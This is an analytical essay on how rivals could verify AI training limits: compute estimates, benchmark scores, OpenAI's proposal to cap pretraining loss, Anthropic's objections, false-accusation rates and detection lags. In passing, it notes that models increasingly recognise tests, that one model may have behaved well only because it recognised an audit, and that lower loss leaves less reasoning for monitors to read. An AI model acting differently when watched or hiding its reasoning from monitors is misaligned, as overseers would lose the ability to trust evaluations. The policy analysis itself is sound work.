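R1 did so well for its compute largely because of RL. The original version of DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher. By the formula above, a gain that large would take about five times the pretraining compute, but R1's later training accounted for only about 5 per cent of the combined cost.

Epoch AI argues that compute spent on RL can add far more capability than the same amount spent on pretraining. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which Epoch thinks was probably built on GPT-4o with additional compute equal to less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch believes that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.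 In a second example, R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of RL.

Both comparisons mix two effects, because RL also taught these models to reason at length and so to use more computation on each answer. They also date from a time when RL runs were small and the easiest gains were still available. A company that now uses as much computation for RL as for pretraining may gain much less from each additional operation. Epoch also stresses that RL needs a strong pretrained model. A rival can't tell from a score how much a company still gains from additional RL, so it can't choose a single value of k for the whole training run.

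Mistaking gains from RL for gains from pretraining can lead to very large errors. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues. If more compute had been the only cause, GPT-5 would have needed 28 times as much as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it used less.

A sudden jump in benchmark scores is weak evidence of a larger training run. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, five points above the previous record. The result was surprisingly high, since the trend that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. A larger training run could explain it, but so could better RL, better data or help from AI in designing the model. The big acceleration of 2024 came with reasoning models, and OpenAI used little compute on the first of them. False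 alarms are also common. When Ho and colleagues looked for accelerations in simulated data that contained none, their method reported one 38 per cent of the time.

### What each kind of limit would allow a rival to check

Suppose two companies agree to stay below 10^26 FLOP and then release models with the same ECI. The first used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The second has algorithms seven months behind the first's, so if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed sixfold each year, it used 1.7 × 10^26. Only the second company broke the agreement, but a rival would have no reason to suspect it more than the first based on benchmark results. If anything, a rival that treated high scores as a sign of a breach would suspect whichever company had the best researchers.

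Under a limit on capability, a model's training compute and algorithms wouldn't matter. If the limit were an ECI of 165, Fable 5.2 at 174 would exceed it by about three times the usual margin of error, and a competitor could establish this by buying access and running the tests. Claude Opus 5, whose September interval had an upper bound of 164.7, would be just under the limit. The companies would have to keep the version of the index, the benchmarks, the tools and the number of tokens a model may use on each answer constant, since changing any of these could move a model across the limit. If a company sells a restricted version alongside the public one, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, the testers would also need access to the restricted version.

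## Pretraining loss as a limit, and whether a rival can measure it

A rival can check a capability limit by running tests, but it can't check a compute limit that way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting pretraining loss, a measure in between capability and compute. It depends on how much compute a developer used for pretraining and how well the developer used it, but not on anything done to the model afterwards.

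### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki called on companies to agree on common limits for training. They would express each limit in log-perplexity, a standard way of reporting pretraining loss, together with other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour.

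Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. The closest he came was a range of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects "further transformative capabilities" but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects the main methods of auditing a model's alignment to keep getting less reliable, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained.

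He chose this measure mainly because he thinks surprising new abilities come mostly from better compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes less space to record. According to 机器之心, he also likes that loss doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and that developers can measure it before they begin RL, which may carry its own risks.

### How log-perplexity works

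To calculate log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, developers run the pretrained model on a text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 50 and 25 per cent, the calculation is:

−ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69 and −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

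log-perplexity ≈ (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04

A model that gave every correct token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69, so Pachocki's range amounts to roughly even odds on each token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those scores are equivalent to giving every correct token a 37 and 40 per cent chance, respectively.

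### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on test code it had kept out of their training data. In an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times.

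GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about 2.5 months at the new rate, or about 18 months at the old one. If the acceleration is real, companies have very little time to negotiate a limit at the top of Pachocki's range.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. According to figures in 机器之心, it fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025 and about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, counting unreleased models. This speed-up is much smaller than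 OpenAI's, so catching up could still explain most of the difference between the two companies.

The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI switched tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser packed more code into each token, each token would have been harder to predict, making the early decline look slower than it was and exaggerating the later speed-up. But the switch came almost two years before the break in the trend, so it can't fully explain the speed-up.

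OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could overstate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which is some evidence against Ord's objection about code.

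The ECI has not accelerated as much as loss. To explain this gap, METR researchers have since suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the cause, a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability.

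### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, and 机器之心 reports that he considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. But he objects to basing a limit on it, partly because loss doesn't capture the gains from RL. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which differs slightly from Epoch's. For example, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and 174 on Epoch's.

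| Model | Pretraining loss on the developer's own code | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

机器之心 took these figures from Kaplan's post, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives matching ones, some rounded. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

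Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He used a linear regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. At any fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If the same holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially since a cap would give companies more reason to look for gains that don't require lower loss.

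Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their products worse. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can change the final loss. Adding other training objectives or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format can also change it. 机器之心 reports his argument that this would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. But a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to look weaker on a capability index, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

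Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. A company could also raise its model's loss with a less extreme change. If a model had a loss of 0.69 and its developer then made it give one token in every hundred a probability of 10^-20, those tokens would add about 0.46 to the average. The loss would then be about 1.15, worse than GPT-3.5's.

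Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because it penalises overconfidence as well as mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens. One is right 80 per cent of the time and always 70 per cent confident in its choice, which gives a loss of 0.53. The other is right 90 per cent of the time but always 99.9 per cent confident, which gives a higher loss of 0.69.

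How serious the risk of gaming is depends on the alternative. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a particular dataset. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call it gameable, but less so than a rule that only requires companies to write a convincing safety case. Davidmanheim's exception matters a lot here, because a company under a binding limit would have a motive for that kind of sabotage.

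Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better. In automated alignment audits, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

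This is thin evidence for the claim about RL. The comparison covers four models from one company, which differ in their pretraining, not in the amount of RL they received. 机器之心 notes Kaplan's caveat that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. OpenAI emphasises that stronger pretraining also carries a risk. As loss falls, a model can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

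### What Kaplan proposes instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work humans still oversee. He would combine this with external evaluators working inside the companies and Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage.

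The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he had already listed advances outside pretraining as a problem. Larsen and colleagues analysed a simpler rule, under which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They concluded that the rule would help somewhat, but less than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger package.

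Combining several measures makes an agreement harder to evade, but overall capability is the only one of these measures that a rival could readily check from outside the company. The others mostly depend on what happens inside it.

### What a rival could measure alone

To check OpenAI's figure of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a competitor would need the model as it was before RL, but OpenAI sells only the finished version. RL rewards a model for good answers, not for predicting somebody else's code, so it changes the probabilities the model gives to each token. Two products built on the same pretrained model could therefore have different losses on the same text, and neither loss might match the pretrained model's.

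The rival would also need the probability of every token in the test text. OpenAI and Google restrict access to these probabilities, but a rival could try to estimate them by giving the model the start of a file, asking for the next token 1,000 times and counting how often the right one comes up. For a file of 681 tokens, this would take 681,000 requests. A right token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably never come up, but it would add as much to the total loss as about 13 tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 2. The method would therefore miss the tokens that add most to the loss, and it would still be measuring the finished model.

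Different tokenisers make it hard to compare companies even when both publish their losses. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* describes a code file of 2,888 characters that becomes 681 tokens for GPT-5.x models and 1,178 tokens with Claude's newest tokeniser. Suppose one model using each tokeniser predicts the file equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 520 for both:

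| Way of averaging | GPT tokeniser | Claude tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 520 / 681 ≈ 0.76 | 520 / 1,178 ≈ 0.44 |
| Loss per character | 520 / 2,888 ≈ 0.18 | 520 / 2,888 ≈ 0.18 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the first model would comply and the second would not, although they are equally good. Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day OpenAI published its proposal, and several OpenAI employees replied that it was easy to adjust for. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes (the fixed units in which computers store text) instead of tokens gives the same result for both models.

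Converting to loss per character makes two companies' figures comparable only if both measured loss on the same text. OpenAI's losses are between 0.7 and 1.0 and Anthropic's between 0.2 and 0.4, but each company used its own private code, and one codebase may be much more repetitive than the other. The companies would need a shared test text that neither had trained on. They would also have to agree on its format, since an unfamiliar format can raise the loss.

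With open-weight models, outsiders can do all this themselves if the developer also publishes the pretrained version. Ivanov ran pretrained versions of models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters on text that appeared after their training data ended, and corrected for differences between their tokenisers. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine, but a large AI company could run it.

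For closed models, a rival has to rely on the developer's disclosures or on an inspector with access to the pretrained model. The inspector runs the model once over the agreed text and reports the loss as a single number, without revealing the parameters or the training data. It is harder to confirm that this is the model behind the product and that nobody has deliberately raised its loss. The inspector would also need the training records to do that.

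## When an estimate is strong enough to show a breach

A rival that estimates a company's training compute from outside can make a false accusation, claiming that the company broke the limit when it didn't, or miss a breach, failing to notice or establish a real violation. If the rival demands a higher estimate before it accuses anyone, it will make fewer false accusations but miss more breaches. It can reduce both errors only by making its estimates more accurate.

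False accusations are a realistic worry. Nesov originally estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, which would have looked like a clear breach of a 10^26 FLOP limit, but he no longer believes that estimate.

### How large a breach has to be

As an illustration, suppose a rival's estimates have a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. The chance that the rival accuses a company is then:

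P = Φ(1.645 × ln(x / T) / ln(F))

Here x is the company's true compute divided by the limit, T is the multiple of the limit at which the rival accuses the company, and F is the error factor, in this case 3. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 per cent, and Φ(1.645) is 95 per cent.

A company exactly at the limit has x = 1. To accuse it only 5 per cent of the time, the rival has to wait for an estimate of more than 3 times the limit. A company that trains at 3 times the limit will then escape half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below that line as above it. To catch 95 per cent of violators, the overshoot has to be 9. Other choices of T give these results:

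| Rival accuses when the estimate exceeds | Chance of accusing a company exactly at the limit | Chance of catching an overshoot of 3 | Overshoot caught 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | 50% | 95% | 3 |
| 1.5 times the limit | 27% | 85% | 4.5 |
| 3 times the limit | 5% | 50% | 9 |
| 5 times the limit | 0.8% | 22% | 15 |

If the rival accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation and a 5 per cent chance of missing a breach, the smallest breach it can reliably detect is the limit multiplied by the square of the estimate's error factor. Epoch AI's three confidence classes have error factors of 3, 10 and 31, so the smallest detectable breaches are 9, 100 and about 960 times the limit. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a rival relying on an estimate in the middle class could be confident of catching a company only if that company had used at least 10^28 FLOP.

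Estimating training compute to within a factor of 3 usually requires the developer's help. Epoch assigns an estimate to its best class when the developer has reported the details, or when the only missing input is something like utilisation, which varies little. One missing detail can be enough to put an estimate in a lower class. MedBERT's developers reported training the small medical model on a single V100 chip for a week, but not which number format they used. The format could change the compute total by a factor of four, so Epoch puts the model in the middle class.

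If an agreement had limited training compute to 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 might have been a detectable breach. Epoch estimated that its training used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and if that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, even the low end is 1.5 times the limit. But the estimate relied on public statements by xAI and Musk, and a company breaking an agreement would keep quiet.

When a rival has to estimate size and data separately, its errors compound. If each carries an independent factor of 3, the two rarely reach their extremes together, so the combined factor is less than 9:

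F = e^(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 4.7

The smallest detectable overshoot is now 4.7², or about 22. If the rival instead assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, any error in the size estimate is squared, so the factor rises from 4.7 to 9 and the smallest detectable overshoot to 9², or 81. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took the roughly fivefold price of Anthropic's Mythos as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. Anyone who combined that guess with a fixed ratio would infer from the price that Anthropic had used 25 times the compute.

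Large errors are also more common in practice than they would be on a bell curve. Half of Li's size estimates for open models were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size. On a bell curve with that spread, about 94 per cent would have been within a factor of 3, but only 86 per cent were. The worst overestimate put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size. A rival that assumed a bell curve would make more false accusations than it expected.

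### How often an accusation would be right

The probability that an accusation is correct depends partly on how many companies cheat, so it can be well below 95 per cent even when a compliant company has only a 5 per cent chance of being accused. Suppose one in ten companies trains at 3 times the limit, the rest train exactly at the limit, and the rival accuses any company it estimates to have trained at more than 3 times the limit. Of every 1,000 companies, 100 are in breach, and the rival catches 50 of them. It also accuses 45 of the 900 compliant companies, so only 50 of its 95 accusations, or 53 per cent, are correct.

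The share of alarms that are correct falls from 91 per cent when half the companies cheat to 9 per cent when one in a hundred does. Most alarms would therefore be false under an agreement that nearly everyone obeys, and the companies might stop taking alarms seriously.

These figures are for the worst case, in which every honest company trains at the limit. A company at half the limit has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly accused, since the estimate would have to be six times too high. If all the honest companies trained at half the limit, 94 per cent of accusations would be right, even if only one company in ten cheated. But companies in a race have a strong incentive to train as close to the limit as they can. The agreement could set the formal limit at half the level that worries its signatories, although they would then give up capability to make up for poor measurement.

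Checking many models also produces more false accusations. With 20 models at the limit and independent errors, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64 per cent. In practice, errors for one company's models are unlikely to be independent. Nesov used the same assumptions for the whole Opus 4 series, so when they turned out to be doubtful, so did the estimates for several models. A rival might mistake those estimates for evidence of repeated cheating.

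### When several estimates are better than one

Taking the geometric mean of two independent estimates, each with an error factor of 3, reduces the error factor to about 2.2 and the smallest detectable overshoot from a factor of 9 to 4.7. The mean has to be geometric because the errors are factors. With four such estimates, the smallest detectable overshoot falls to a factor of 3. Adding a much worse estimate helps little. For example, combining an estimate that has an error factor of 3 with one that has an error factor of 10 only reduces the error factor to 2.7, even with more weight on the better estimate.

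The gain from averaging shrinks when the estimates share assumptions. If the errors of two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the detectable overshoot only to a factor of 6.7, and adding more estimates with the same correlation can't bring it below 4.7.

Estimates from price and speed share assumptions in this way. If a rival's chips are faster and cheaper to run than an analyst assumes, both make the model look smaller than it is. Tests of rare facts and famous texts share other assumptions, and both can be wrong if a model refuses many questions or was trained on more reference books. Price and rare facts are a better pair, because a company's choice of chips doesn't affect how many founding dates its model can recall. However, price and speed give only a maximum size, so they can undermine an accusation based on rare facts but can't strengthen it.

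More evidence about size also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the amount of training data, the other input to the 6ND rule. With four independent estimates of size and one of data, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the smallest detectable overshoot falls from a factor of 22 to about 12. Knowing the size exactly would still leave it at 9.

A rival with several methods may also be tempted to report whichever gives the highest number. If it runs five independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant company, and makes an accusation when any one of them crosses the line, the chance of a false accusation rises to 23 per cent. Changing the scoring rules has a similar effect. The first version of Li's test estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters, according to *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, while the revised version gives 1.6 trillion.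 If the size limit were 1.5 trillion and a rival made an accusation when an estimate reached three times the limit, it would have accused Anthropic using the first version but not the second. The companies would need to agree on the method before they saw any results.

### Checking a declared figure

A more promising approach is to have each company declare its model's size, training data, hardware and compute, and let its rivals test the declaration. Instead of guessing every input, rivals can check whether the declared numbers agree with each other and with the product. A company that lies has to keep all the numbers consistent, and a later leak or audit could disprove its specific claims.

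The companies would first have to agree on how to count, since Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring training compute. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chipmakers do when stating speeds. A company that counted the pair as one operation would declare half as much compute for the same run. The declaration would also have to list RL compute separately, because Epoch's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that a single total can hide how much RL contributes to capability.

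Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a company declares a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active, pretrained on 35 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The company declares another 1.2 × 10^25 for RL, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25, and says it used 30,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips could have performed 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time at full 16-bit speed, so utilisation was about 42 per cent, which is normal.

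The rivals then test the product. Its average price is $6 per million tokens, and it generates 45 tokens a second on what the company declares to be 64 H100s, with parameters stored in 8 bits. A second company sells its model at the same price and speed, on the same declared hardware, but declares only 300 billion parameters, 60 billion of them active, and 35 trillion tokens. The rivals' results are:

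| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Declared total parameters | 2 trillion | 300 billion |
| Maximum from MIRI's price line | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Maximum from speed | 4.8 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| Estimate from rare facts, with 90 per cent range | 1.4 trillion (0.4 to 4.5) | 3 trillion (0.9 to 9.6) |
| Minimum from famous texts | 405 billion | 405 billion |

The first company's declared size is consistent with every test. The second company's declared size fits the price and speed, but it is below the minimum estimated from famous texts and a tenth of the estimate from rare facts. If the declared size were true, the rare-facts estimate would be ten times too high, a larger overestimate than for any of the 93 open models in Li's comparison. The declared size is therefore probably false.

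The rivals have still not shown that the second company broke the limit. If its model has 3 trillion parameters, and the declared share of active parameters and number of training tokens are correct, pretraining took 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the limit. At the low end of the range, it took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the limit. If the agreement treated a false declaration as a violation in itself, the rivals could act without establishing whether the company had exceeded the limit.

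Passing every test does not clear the first company either. It could have trained on 105 trillion tokens instead of 35 trillion and reported only a third of its chip time to hide the difference. Its pretraining compute would then be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the model's price and speed would be the same. By the formula from Ho and colleagues, the extra compute would add about 4.4 ECI points, which the company could easily attribute to better data. If it had also spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining, the true total would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the declared figure. The company could also have distilled this model from a larger unreleased one and left the larger model out of its declaration.

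Even estimates of a model's size leave a developer plenty of room to lie. Li's 90 per cent ranges are so wide that a declared size of 2 trillion parameters would be consistent with the estimates for at least 25 of the 33 closed and open models in the paper's main list.

Checking a model's identity is easier than checking its size. Li cites a test by Gao and colleagues, who compared 31 services selling access to Llama models with the originals that Meta had published. Eleven gave answers with a different statistical pattern, which could be detected with about ten samples per prompt. Closed models have no public original, but a company could deposit a copy with an auditor, who could compare it with the product in the same way. A mismatch might only mean that the company had compressed the model to save memory. If the two matched, the auditor could count the product's parameters exactly from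 the copy, leaving the training data as the main unknown.

### What an accused company could answer

An accused company could offer several innocent explanations, most of which outsiders couldn't distinguish from a breach. If the accusation rests on high benchmark scores, the company could credit better research. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov suggests that methods that became available in 2026 may triple what a developer gets from each operation. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company with those methods could match it with 10^26. A rival that didn't know about them would overestimate the compute by a factor of three, exactly enough to trigger an accusation under the rule above.

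Todd lists an unusually large increase in training compute as only one of several possible explanations for a sudden jump in an Anthropic model's scores. The jump was a single result, and the company may have been catching up after lagging behind. The model may also have picked up general skills at acting as an agent, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers more productive.

Different accusations call for different evidence:

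| Innocent explanation | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms or data | Small training runs with the old and new methods, which an inspector can compare |
| Heavy use of RL | Separate records of pretraining and RL compute |
| More computation for each answer | Scores from a repeat of the tests with the same number of output tokens for every model |
| High profit margin or slow chips | The parameter count of the model on the company's servers |
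| Training data rich in obscure facts | The parameter count, and a sample of the data |
| A different way of counting operations | Chip-hours and utilisation, from which an inspector can recalculate the total |

Rivals could repeat the benchmark tests, but the rest of the evidence is inside the company. Better algorithms are the most awkward explanation to document, because the proof would reveal what makes the company competitive. An inspector could examine the algorithms and report only whether they explain the score.

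Records of chip use would settle most disputes about a model's total training compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log each job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. They want to verify how companies divide their compute between research and other uses, but the same logs could show how much went into one model. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that accuracy held for a single model's total, and plus or minus 6 per cent were a 90 per cent interval, an inspector could reliably detect a model trained with about 1.12 times the permitted compute.

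Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do part of this work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how the company divides its compute as one of the figures the evaluators would monitor.

Without an agreement, a company's refusal to open its records proves little, because AI companies normally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. If an agreement required signatories to open their logs to an inspector on request, a rival's estimate would only have to be strong enough to justify an inspection. The rival could then act on an estimate of 1.5 times the limit, instead of 3 times. This would catch 85 per cent of companies that had used three times the limit, but it would also lead to inspections of about a quarter of those that had stopped exactly at the limit.

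## How long after a breach a release can reveal it

An inspector reading a company's chip logs could spot a forbidden training run while it is still going. A rival that relies on released models has to wait until the company finishes training and releases a model, and then needs more time to test it and argue that a breach occurred. The detection lag is the time between a company crossing an agreed limit and a rival being able to establish that it did.

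### The four stages of detection lag

| Stage | Who controls its length |
|---|---|
| From crossing the limit to the end of training | The violator |
| From the end of training to release | The violator |
| From release to a usable estimate | Mostly the rivals, though the violator can restrict access |
| From the estimate to an agreed finding | Both sides, since the violator can contest the estimate and withhold records |

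A company that deliberately breaks a compute limit won't stop training at the moment it crosses. If the run uses compute at a steady rate, the time left after the crossing is:

t = T × (1 − 1/x)

Here T is the length of the whole run and x is the overshoot. A 90-day run that ends at 3 times the limit crosses it on day 30 and continues for another 60 days. A run of the same length that ends at 1.5 times the limit crosses it on day 60 and continues for another 30. For runs of equal length, larger breaches are easier to detect but have been going on longer when training ends. A violator can shorten this stage by using more chips. With a million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, it could reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about nine days.

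A developer that breaches a limit on pretraining loss does so before RL starts. It may breach a capability limit late in RL, and might not notice until it tests the model. But it would often have some warning because, as Kaplan points out, developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be.

The main pressure on a violator to release its model soon is commercial, since an unreleased model brings in no sales. That pressure weakens if the company can earn enough from older models, or if the new one is worth more as a tool for its own researchers.

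### How long companies hold models back

According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, so the gap was six and a half to seven and a half months. It isn't clear what "finished training" meant, and OpenAI may have kept adjusting the model with human feedback. The August date is still the relevant one for a compute limit, because any later adjustments probably took very little compute.

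Exact dates for the end of training are rare, but an announcement or a sign of internal use shows that a model existed by then. Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places the company's staff access to Claude Mythos Preview before the model's release, which Forecasting AI Futures dates to 7 April 2026.

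The best recent evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Its report has an appendix that lists four unreleased models, with the dates when Anthropic trained them, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026):

| Model | End of training or earliest public evidence | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 months |
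| o3 | Announced 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" | Trained in 2022 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 3 years and 10 months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Trained in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Trained in August and September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Trained in September and October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | A few days |

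Companies need time for safety tests, and some models are experiments that they never meant to sell, so these gaps are not evidence of bad faith. But a violator could give the same reasons for a delay.

Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest public model 新智元 lists. Customers soon had something as good, because by early December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which scores 179.4 on the same scale. But by then the company already had the stronger internal model on Kaplan's chart. OpenAI's loss chart of 22 November also ends with an unreleased model from that month, 机器之心 reported. Rivals who test released products are therefore studying an earlier generation, even when the wait for each model is short.

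### From release to an estimate and a finding

Benchmark scores are the first evidence available. Epoch AI's table includes tests of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, so a company that cooperates can remove the wait for scores after release. Without cooperation, a rival can run its own tests within days of release, although it may need longer to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If so, even compliance with a capability limit will take longer to check.

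Size estimates can come almost as quickly, but the early ones may not be usable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and the first version of Li's rare-facts test gave an estimate of its size before the end of the month. Li's revision roughly halved that estimate, so a rival that had relied on it would have had to change its evidence.

Training compute takes much longer to become known. The SemiAnalysis leak about GPT-4 came about four months after release and 11 months after training ended, and Jensen Huang's supporting remark came eight months after that. Epoch AI's table still had no figure for GPT-5.2's training compute more than six months after OpenAI released the model in December 2025. Wrong estimates can last just as long. Nesov abandoned his figure for Claude Opus 4.6 because of a disclosure Anthropic made ten months after the model went on sale.

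No AI company has yet had to answer a formal accusation of breaking a training limit, so there is no direct evidence on how long an agreed finding would take. The nearest comparison is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, 12 weeks after starting. Anthropic had invited METR in, whereas a company accused of cheating could take weeks to agree on who should inspect it and what they may see.

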